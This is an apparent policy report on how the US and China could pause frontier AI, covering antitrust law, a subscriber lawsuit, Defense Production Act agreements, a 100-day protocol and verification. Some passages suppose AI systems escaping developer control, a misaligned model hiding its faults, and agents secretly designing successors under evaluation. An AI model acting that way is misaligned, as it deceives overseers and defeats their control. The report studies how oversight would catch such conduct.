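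American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors more strictly than a company's decision to slow down alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. Anthropic could therefore delay its own model for six weeks without an antitrust problem, but if it agreed with OpenAI that both would wait, a court would have to assess how the agreement affected competition.

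Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se", and do not consider evidence of their benefits. Price fixing is the standard example, and an agreement to limit output can be another. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

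A joint delay of new models could count as a limit on output, which would make it illegal per se, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The companies would argue that the rule of reason should apply because a safety pause is unlike a plan to raise prices. Even under that rule, public safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they feared that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that defendants cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

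That is close to what AI companies would have to argue, because their reason for a joint pause is that competition makes each of them move too fast. They could try to argue instead that a pause would lead to a safer product, which customers would trust and buy more of. This argument is stronger for a short delay to fix a specific flaw than for a general slowdown.

There is also reason to be wary when technology companies agree to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting to the conspiracy. AI companies could likewise agree to "pace" something that was expensive for them but good for the public.

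Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and each company involved can be liable for the damage that all of them caused. Deliberate violations can also be crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies from working together on safety, even when their fears have little legal basis.

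### The subscribers' lawsuit and the waiver debate

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, their case centres on September 12, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

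The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down for safety reasons. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). This second concession weakens the complaint's use of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as evidence of earlier coordination. The letter asked the US government to act, and the Constitution generally protects such joint requests, even when the resulting law would reduce competition.

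The plaintiffs' harder task is to show that there was an agreement at all. Publicly agreeing with Amodei's opinion is different from promising to delay a model, and courts normally dismiss a case if the facts are just as consistent with companies acting independently. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on dates or limits. They would also have to show that the slowdown had harmed them, even though all four companies kept releasing models. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

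Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or for legislation. They were partly talking about different things. Altman had promised to invite independent evaluators into OpenAI's offices, which the company can do without anyone's permission. The common limits in Amodei's plan would need an agreement, and so would be much riskier without legal protection.

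"Waiver" is also a misleading word for what the president can offer. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, and the FTC can say that it sees no violation, but neither can stop customers or state governments from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known of and approved their efforts to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to approve such plans and the companies had not used it. If the White House informally asked five AI companies to pause together, they would be in much the same position.

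Trump showed no interest in granting a waiver that September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". A later request might have a better chance if it came with an agreement he had made himself.

### Legal shields for a joint pause

The simplest protection is a government order to halt. If the government orders each company to stop, the companies have made no agreement with one another for section 1 to prohibit. If the government has no power to order a halt, it can choose among several weaker protections.

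Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out, or ask the FTC for an opinion. Just Security says this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent danger. But the agencies can work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days, and that April the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical suppliers to distribute protective equipment. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance.

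A statute could also stop private suits. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies still worried, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that protected them. A bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do the same for AI and also cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing models. The delay would have to address a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons or a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce that risk. An article in Just Security supports the bill, and was written by people from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

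The strongest protection already in force is section 708 of the DPA, which lets companies make "voluntary agreements" under government supervision. It does not expire with the rest of the act on December 11, because Congress exempted it from the expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). For an AI pause, it would work as follows:

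1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, as the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires, and can put a senior official such as the Commerce Secretary in charge.
2. That official consults the Attorney General and the head of the FTC at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
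3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The government normally announces these a week ahead, opens them to the public and keeps a full record, but can close them to protect secrets.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
5. The companies carry out the pause while the Justice Department and the FTC monitor them. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can end it sooner.

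A company that follows these steps has a defence if a customer or prosecutor brings an antitrust case. It has to prove that it kept to the agreement, and the government must have authorised and actively supervised what it did. The company loses the defence if it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The defence would therefore cover delaying a training run as agreed, but not discussing subscription prices with rivals after the meeting. Section 708 also offers some protection against suits for breach of contract, which would help a laboratory that had promised a customer its next model by a certain date.

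During the pandemic, the government used section 708 to set up an agreement that allowed manufacturers and distributors to share information and coordinate supplies of protective equipment, medicines and other medical goods. Trump delegated the power to the health and homeland security secretaries on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect on August 17. The process took almost five months during an emergency, and FEMA still had to develop more detailed plans for particular goods.

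A more recent case went no faster. In June 2026 Trump invoked section 708 so that weapons makers could work together on munitions shortages. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that this step took nine months to prepare. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quoted Michael Cadenazzi, the defence official responsible, as saying he had been working on an agreement since about September. An agreement among AI companies could come together faster, because there are only a handful of them and officials could draft the findings and the agreement before an emergency. The required notices alone take a little over two weeks, so about a month is plausible if everyone is ready. Without preparation, a six-month pause could be nearly over before the agreement was in place.

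It is also uncertain whether section 708 covers an agreement to hold a technology back. The FTC describes these agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems that harm defence preparedness, and both the pandemic and munitions agreements were meant to increase supply. A 2009 amendment helps the case for a pause. Congress replaced the section's reference to "the expansion of productive capacity and supply" with "national defense", according to notes in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the DPA defines national defence broadly, including preparing for and responding to national emergencies. A pause to keep AI agents from attacking power grids would fit that definition better than a pause simply to gain time. However, the section's heading still mentions expanding production, and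 no court has ruled on an agreement of this kind.

The agreement would bind only the companies that joined. If Meta refused to sign, the others could pause without fear of an American antitrust suit, but they could not make Meta stop. They could still be liable under European competition law, which also bans agreements that limit technical development.

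## A temporary emergency protocol that combines the instruments

A government that wanted to hold back frontier AI within weeks would probably need several instruments at once, because each one fails at a different point.

| Instrument | Time to adopt | Whom it binds | How others find a breach | Penalty | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Months at best, usually years | States | Inspections, if the text provides for them | Legal claims and countermeasures | Formal notice, often months ahead |
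| Executive agreement | Days to months, once a text exists | States | As for a treaty | As for a treaty | The president can usually give notice alone |
| Political commitment | A day | Nobody, legally | Intelligence, plus any inspections the leaders agree on | Retaliation and embarrassment | At any time |
| Reciprocal national rules | Days under existing powers, longer if Congress must act | Companies in each country | Each government polices its own companies and watches the other's | Fines at home, and the other country lifts its rule | At any time |
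| Laboratory commitment | A day | The company, if a contract or law makes the promise enforceable | Evaluators inside the company, and employees who speak up | Lawsuits and lost business | By announcement |

A joint statement by two presidents could start a slowdown the same day, but OpenAI and DeepSeek would have no duty to obey it, so each government would also bind its own companies with a domestic order. Because a domestic order is not a commitment to the other country, each government would send the other the text of its order and keep it in force only while the other government's order remained in force. This would create a penalty for breaking the joint statement, since American companies could resume training if Chinese companies did.

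Officials can count the chips in a data centre without learning what researchers do with them. A charter among the companies could govern that use, for example by limiting how they use existing models to build new ones, and evaluators inside the laboratories could check compliance. Once negotiators had a text, an executive agreement could add a legal duty between the two states and firm rights of entry for inspectors.

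Combining the instruments does not help if nobody notices a breach. Several of them would also rely on the same intelligence reports, so one wrong report could trigger all their penalties at once.

### "The Scramble"

The most specific plan of this kind is "The Scramble", an essay from September 2026. In its scenario, a US president fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could escape human control. The president calls AI executives and national security advisers to an emergency meeting. The essay's model is the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy managed over 13 days with about 15 advisers and incomplete information.

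The government would take two to four weeks to reach a first deal. An interim deal with China would then last about three months. It would rest mainly on executive action and set strict requirements for data centres above a certain size. During those months the two countries would work out a durable deal, which would resemble a treaty and might involve Congress and other countries.

The president would also ask the leading American companies to sign a "Pacing Charter", in which they would list what they would not do and how they would prove it to one another and to the government. The charter would be voluntary, but the government could reward companies that signed and pressure those that refused.

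The interim deal would let companies continue development until they came close to recursive self-improvement. This makes it easier to accept than an immediate halt, but harder to define. Somebody would have to recognise in time that a company had reached that point, and the essay leaves open how. AI was already doing a large share of the leading laboratories' research by the summer of 2026, so a company could argue for months about whether it had reached the line.

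The essay also argues that verification specialists are working on the wrong things. Fewer than 100 people work on verification full time, but once a crisis began, the government might fund it as it did COVID vaccines, and that number could grow a hundredfold or more. The essay therefore recommends that specialists leave elaborate cryptographic methods until later and prepare what officials would trust immediately, such as satellite monitoring, chip accounting and inspection procedures. This is persuasive for the first month but less so for the third, because engineers need time to build new monitoring equipment and let others try to fool it, and extra money can only partly shorten that time.

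### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, covers a much longer period. It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China follow Plan A, the course its authors think they should take. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", in which frontier companies publish their algorithms but keep their model weights private. The two countries then together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems help researchers work out how to make stronger ones safe.

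Plan A depends on much better verification than "The Scramble" does. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the rest. Equipment to monitor what the chips were doing would take another one to two years to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

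The plan also prepares for the deal to collapse. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each country's new computing power would be within its rival's reach, so neither could count on keeping it if the race resumed. Semafor wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

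Kokotajlo and "The Scramble" have different goals in mind for a three-month period. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. A misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, and developers might have to abandon and restart several training runs. "The Scramble" would use the three months only to negotiate a better deal. If Kokotajlo is right, though, an interim deal that expired without a successor would have done little to make AI safer.

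A limit on computing also leaves researchers free to look for better algorithms. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. This problem matters less in a three-month protocol than in a ten-year plan.

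### Should strong verification come first?

Another view is that the United States should make no deal with China until it has reliable technical means of verifying compliance. In June 2026 the US government considered those tools too immature to support a treaty, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

The verification tools are still new. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The system records network traffic and repeats part of the computation to check that the chips did what their operator claims. A frontier data centre can have thousands of racks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, also finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity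 and need more testing.

But a pause is still possible with poor tools, though more expensive. As David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building is idle, but it is much harder to confirm that a busy one is only serving customers.

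Waiting for strong verification makes sense for a deal that will last years, because nobody would keep the data centres shut down that long. For a three-month deal, governments could cover only the largest sites and accept the cost of shutting them down.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two things that the later tools might check: that chips are only running permitted models (inference), and that training stays within an agreed limit. The second is probably harder to check but would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against relying only on inference verification. A durable deal that could verify only inference would have to ban all training at the sites it covered.

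### What governments could check in the first weeks

| Existing means | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Construction, cooling equipment and heat at large sites | What the chips are computing |
| Intelligence services | Hidden sites or secret orders, through insiders and intercepted messages | Plans that a small, careful group keeps to itself |
| Chip sales and customs records | Where large shipments went | Smuggled and resold chips |
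| Power use | Whether a declared site is idle | Whether a busy site is training a model or serving customers |
| On-site inspectors | How many chips a site has and how cables connect them | Unknown sites, and research on algorithms |

Inspectors would make the biggest difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments could send them immediately, without new technology, but only if the other side opened its data centres. The alternative is a mechanism on the chip that reports its location, which China is unlikely to accept quickly. Free Times reports that Nvidia was rebuked in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

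Inspecting the cables between chips is a promising way to check whether a facility is equipped for large training runs. Such a run needs fast links among thousands of chips, while serving a model to customers can be done with far fewer chips. An inspector can see whether the links are there without reading any code. A developer could still train across slower connections, but less efficiently.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check, because much of the work consists of running a model many times, which serving customers also involves. The checks would reveal little about how a laboratory used its existing models. A company could obey every limit on training while thousands of AI agents designed its next model.

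Inspectors may learn too much as well as too little. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that chip inventories and usage records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Better AI would later let a rival learn more from the same records. The article describes a similar problem in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical calculation.

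Some of this bargaining could happen before a crisis. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear inspections to propose an exchange between verification experts, and urges technical preparation even when a political opening looks unlikely. If the experts had already agreed on how to count chips, the presidents would not have to settle that question within two weeks.

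### An illustrative protocol from day 0 to day 100

The following protocol is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are examples.

| Day | Step | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers confirm the trigger, the president asks American companies to hold large training runs, and Washington alerts Beijing | Informal request and incident channel |
| 5 | The US government orders companies to declare their large data centres and current runs | Domestic order |
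| 10 | Each American company signs the charter's terms in a separate letter to the government | Laboratory commitment |
| 14 | The two governments exchange texts and site lists, and both sets of limits begin | Political commitment and reciprocal national rules |
| 21 | Inspectors make their first visits | Political commitment |
| 35 | A supervised agreement among the American companies replaces their separate letters | Section 708 |
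| 45 | Both sides compare the site lists with chip records and power use | Political commitment |
| 75 | Negotiators exchange drafts of a longer agreement | Executive agreement, in draft |
| 100 | The governments decide whether to extend the limits | Political commitment and national rules |

The protocol takes effect if government testers and an independent evaluator both find that a model can carry out the main steps of building a better successor without human help, or if an AI system escapes its developer's control and causes serious damage. Requiring two testers to agree in the first case makes it harder for one of them to start a crisis by mistake, or for a company to start one to hurt a rival.

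The limits cover every data centre with more computing power than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A site just under the threshold could therefore still complete a training run about nine times as large as the one estimated for DeepSeek-R1. A lower threshold would cover such sites, but inspectors would have many more buildings to visit in the first weeks.

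At each covered site, technicians disconnect the fast links that join chips into groups of more than 1,000. A group of 1,000 could do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by day 100, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 took to train. The site can keep serving customers with models that existed on day 0. The rule applies to whole sites, so a company cannot move computing power from one restricted model to another, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026.

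Safety research continues within these groups. Researchers may test existing models, study their internal workings and adjust them with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. They may use AI agents to look for flaws, but not to design or train a successor. Only people inside the laboratory could check how the agents are used, so the charter requires each company to admit independent evaluators and show them what its agents are doing.

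The American companies first sign separately to reduce the antitrust risk. A supervised agreement under section 708 later gives them an antitrust defence. A company that challenged the government's order in court might still get the order suspended before day 100.

China would need to issue its own order. A Chinese government framework already lists recursive self-improvement and escape from test environments among the risks of AI, but it is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Regulators could still instruct developers quickly, but the US government would need to see the instruction in writing.

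Both governments have some experience restraining their leading companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes China moving to restrict its most capable models to approved users, which resembles the American export controls on Anthropic. Controlling who uses a finished model is easier than controlling training, but both would involve largely the same officials and companies.

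The text that Washington sends to Beijing could be very short:

> The United States intends to ensure that, until day 100, no company trains an AI model on more than 1,000 connected chips at any covered site in the United States, or at any covered site abroad that an American company controls. It intends to continue for as long as China applies the same limit.

China's text would mirror it. The phrase "intends to" keeps the promise non-binding. An annex lists the covered sites and allows each side ten inspections on 72 hours' notice. It also requires officials to report through the incident channel within 24 hours if an AI system escapes control, a covered site reconnects its chips or a company refuses an order.

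### A suspected breach on day 50

Suppose that on day 50 an American satellite detects heat from a warehouse in western China that is not on the list. Intelligence suggests that the warehouse draws 60 megawatts, enough to run around 43,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 67 days. If they started on day 35, they would finish on day 102.

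Washington first uses the incident channel to give the location and ask for an explanation within 48 hours, without disclosing how it found the site. The building might be a bitcoin mine or a metal works, or a provincial government might have left its own data centre off the list. Chinese officials could clear up an honest mistake before either president accused the other in public.

Under the exchanged texts, an unlisted site with more than 10,000 chips is itself a breach, so Washington does not have to prove that anyone is training a model there. Because no court could enforce the texts, Washington asks for one of its ten inspections. By day 55 inspectors could be counting chips and following cables, and the matter ends if they find bitcoin machines.

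If inspectors find 43,000 connected AI chips, Beijing can use the Chinese order to close the site and punish its operator, and inspectors can confirm that the site's power use has dropped. Washington would have good reason to accept this and continue with the protocol, even if it suspected that Beijing had known about the chips all along. The American companies' charter would not help, because the operator never signed it.

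The protocol is difficult to apply if Beijing refuses an inspection, perhaps by saying that the warehouse belongs to the military. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons, and neither army will want foreigners in its buildings. A compromise could let inspectors count covered racks from a distance. If Beijing refused that as well, Washington could give formal notice on day 57 and release American companies from the limits 14 days later, on day 71. By then the secret run would be more than half finished, and the companies would still have to reconnect their chips.

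Under the detection-delay condition worked out earlier, that delay might be short enough to deter an ordinary breach, but not one that could win a lasting lead. The governments could shorten the notice to seven days for unlisted sites. They could also agree on smaller penalties to use first, such as a stop to chip sales. *Proving the Negative* recommends settling in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Otherwise, officials would have to invent penalties during a dispute.

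A breach at an American company could look different. An evaluator might notice that agents supposedly testing a model were designing its successor. Satellites and power meters would show nothing unusual. Under the charter, the evaluator would tell the US government, which would order the company to stop and would inform Beijing. China would have to take most of this on trust. American officials would be worse off if the same breach happened at a Chinese company, because Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory.

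### Would China cheat?

China or the United States might cheat, and how much that would matter depends largely on how large a project either could hide. In Plan A's scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. The AI Futures Project expects such a project to fall far behind the open ones.

The comparison is less reassuring during a halt, because the open projects are not advancing. By the arithmetic above, 500,000 chips could do 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 17 times as much as the run in the day-50 example. But the chips would need about 700 megawatts, so a cheat would probably have to spread them over many sites and accept slower training.

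A short protocol leaves a government little time to cheat. It could not plan, build and fill a large secret data centre in 100 days, so it would need to have one already. It could more easily do work that no inspector would notice, such as researching algorithms or preparing for the next training run. That work would bring real gains, but a country that keeps to the limits could make many of them too.

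### Would the United States lose its lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. Anthropic published it four months before Dario Amodei called for pacing. Vice President JD Vance has also warned that an American slowdown could give China the advantage.

If only the United States stopped, it could lose much of its lead. "The Scramble" puts China about six months behind the American frontier, so a 100-day halt would use up more than half of that lead if China kept its pace. But the essay predicts that China would slow down, because Chinese companies learn from American advances and train on the output of American models. Its guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument, and now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite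 China to match it.

If both sides stopped, the lead would stay roughly the same, apart from what each side learned in the meantime. The objection is stronger against Plan A, which would have American companies publish their methods and let Chinese companies catch up. A president could reject Plan A and still accept a 100-day pause.

### Would either side accept the terms?

Neither Xi nor Trump wanted an AI slowdown in the autumn of 2026. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for one as fearmongering, and Trump wanted AI "exactly where it is", according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes incident reporting and crisis communication as the most feasible forms of cooperation, because countries face the same race as companies.

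Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a reason to doubt that a crisis would change this. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, and verification would not settle that dispute. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also reinforce the Chinese suspicion that safety is an excuse for holding China back.

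Whether China would agree to a halt depends largely on which country its leaders expect to win the AI race. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese agreement is plausible because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The Brussels Times describes China as closing the gap and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. If so, a halt would stop China just as its advantages began to matter. Chinese leaders who held the second view could still accept a 100-day halt if they were frightened enough, because a halt that short would not decide who finishes first, but they would be much harder to persuade again.

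American voters might be easier to persuade than either president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### Could a weak deal be worse than none?

A weak deal could make leaders feel safe while the most dangerous work continued in an unmonitored laboratory. It could also expose secrets to inspectors, restrain only the companies that obeyed, and use up the political will for a better deal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms, partly because governments might regulate badly. They still support preparing for it because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible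 without preparation.

Chips would also accumulate during a halt. Kokotajlo worries that if a long deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. This is a good reason to keep a weak deal short. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, it would grow by about 35% in 100 days and ninefold in two years.

A deal this short doesn't need perfect verification. Panda advises against planning only for the worst case, and the 1963 test ban was useful although it left out the tests that were hardest to detect. Inspectors could check nearly everything the protocol above requires, except its rule on using AI agents in research. That rule is the weakest part of the protocol and also the one most closely related to recursive self-improvement. If the crisis had begun because AI agents were building their own successors, disconnecting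 cables for 100 days might slow that work without stopping it, and both governments would need to know that when they signed.

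## How a temporary protocol ends, is renewed or becomes permanent

On the last day of the 100-day protocol, the US and Chinese governments decide whether to extend the limits. The limits could also end in other ways, under rules that depend on whether the text is legally binding.

| Ending | If the text is binding | If it is a political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The duties stop on that date | The promise lapses on that date |
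| Vote to renew | Both governments must consent, unless the text says otherwise | Both issue a new statement |
| Safety condition met | The limits loosen or end as the text provides | Both announce that they are satisfied |
| Withdrawal by one party | Only as the text allows, and usually not at all if it is silent | At any time |
| Collapse after a breach | The other party can suspend or end the agreement if the breach is serious | The other party stops complying |
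| Replacement by statute and treaty | The later treaty takes over if the parties intend it to | The later law or treaty takes over |

### The default rules for leaving

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets rules for ending binding agreements. Under Article 54, a treaty can end as its own text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least 12 months' notice. A 100-day agreement without an exit clause would expire long before that notice period ended.

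Article 60 covers a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The hidden warehouse with 43,000 chips in the earlier example would probably qualify, while a site list that arrived two days late would not. In an agreement between two countries, the injured party can suspend or end it. If there are more parties, the others must agree unanimously to end the agreement. One country can still suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret attempt to build superintelligence probably would.

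Even then, Article 65 normally requires the injured party to notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, which is almost as long as the protocol lasts. Article 65 makes an exception for special urgency, but negotiators would be safer writing a shorter procedure into the protocol.

Article 62 allows a country to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, must remove an essential basis of their consent, and must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. But negotiators who had discussed that danger could hardly say later that they had not foreseen it.

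None of these articles applies to a political commitment. The illustrative protocol would be only a political commitment until an executive agreement replaced it, so either government could leave immediately without breaking international law. The governments could still write similar procedures into a non-binding text.

### When would it be safe to lift the limits?

Finke surveyed the exit terms of earlier agreements: the START nuclear treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the two ozone agreements. None of them defines when its purpose has been fulfilled and it can end. Their exit terms mostly cover how a country may leave when the purpose has not been fulfilled.

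These exit clauses have had mixed results. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice but no reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country to cite "extraordinary events" and give three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it a day before it took effect. In 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice, and many countries still do not recognise its withdrawal.

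Finke's own proposal is for an agreement among China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used in training. The parties would raise the cap in steps, each time they met what Finke calls a relaxation condition. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition shows whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to keep the cap in place.
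2. Preservation of sovereignty: a country that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition, using evidence they all trust.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked before.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic gains from it. Verifiability might deserve a higher place in a deal between two rivals, because an accurate condition will not help Washington and Beijing if they cannot agree whether they have met it.

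| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the cap is meant to stay | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
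| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Depends on the conditions | High | Depends on the conditions | Medium |

Progress in safety scores highest for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an attempt to measure how well a system resisted misuse. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the test to the public. If the first result had been the condition for relaxation, governments would have raised the cap based on evidence that the public test soon contradicted.

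An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A year without incidents involving capped models would also provide little evidence about the stronger models that would follow.

Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions until later. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 ozone convention, which committed countries mainly to research. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

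The weakness is that a country that wants to leave can end the agreement after five years by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. Finke gives a fixed time limit a low mark for accuracy.

### Is four months' notice too long?

Finke would let a country withdraw because of extraordinary events after four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had shorter notice periods.

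A four-month notice period is already tight for a five-year agreement. Even if a member detected the construction and gave notice on the day it began, the cap would lift only as the rival site opened.

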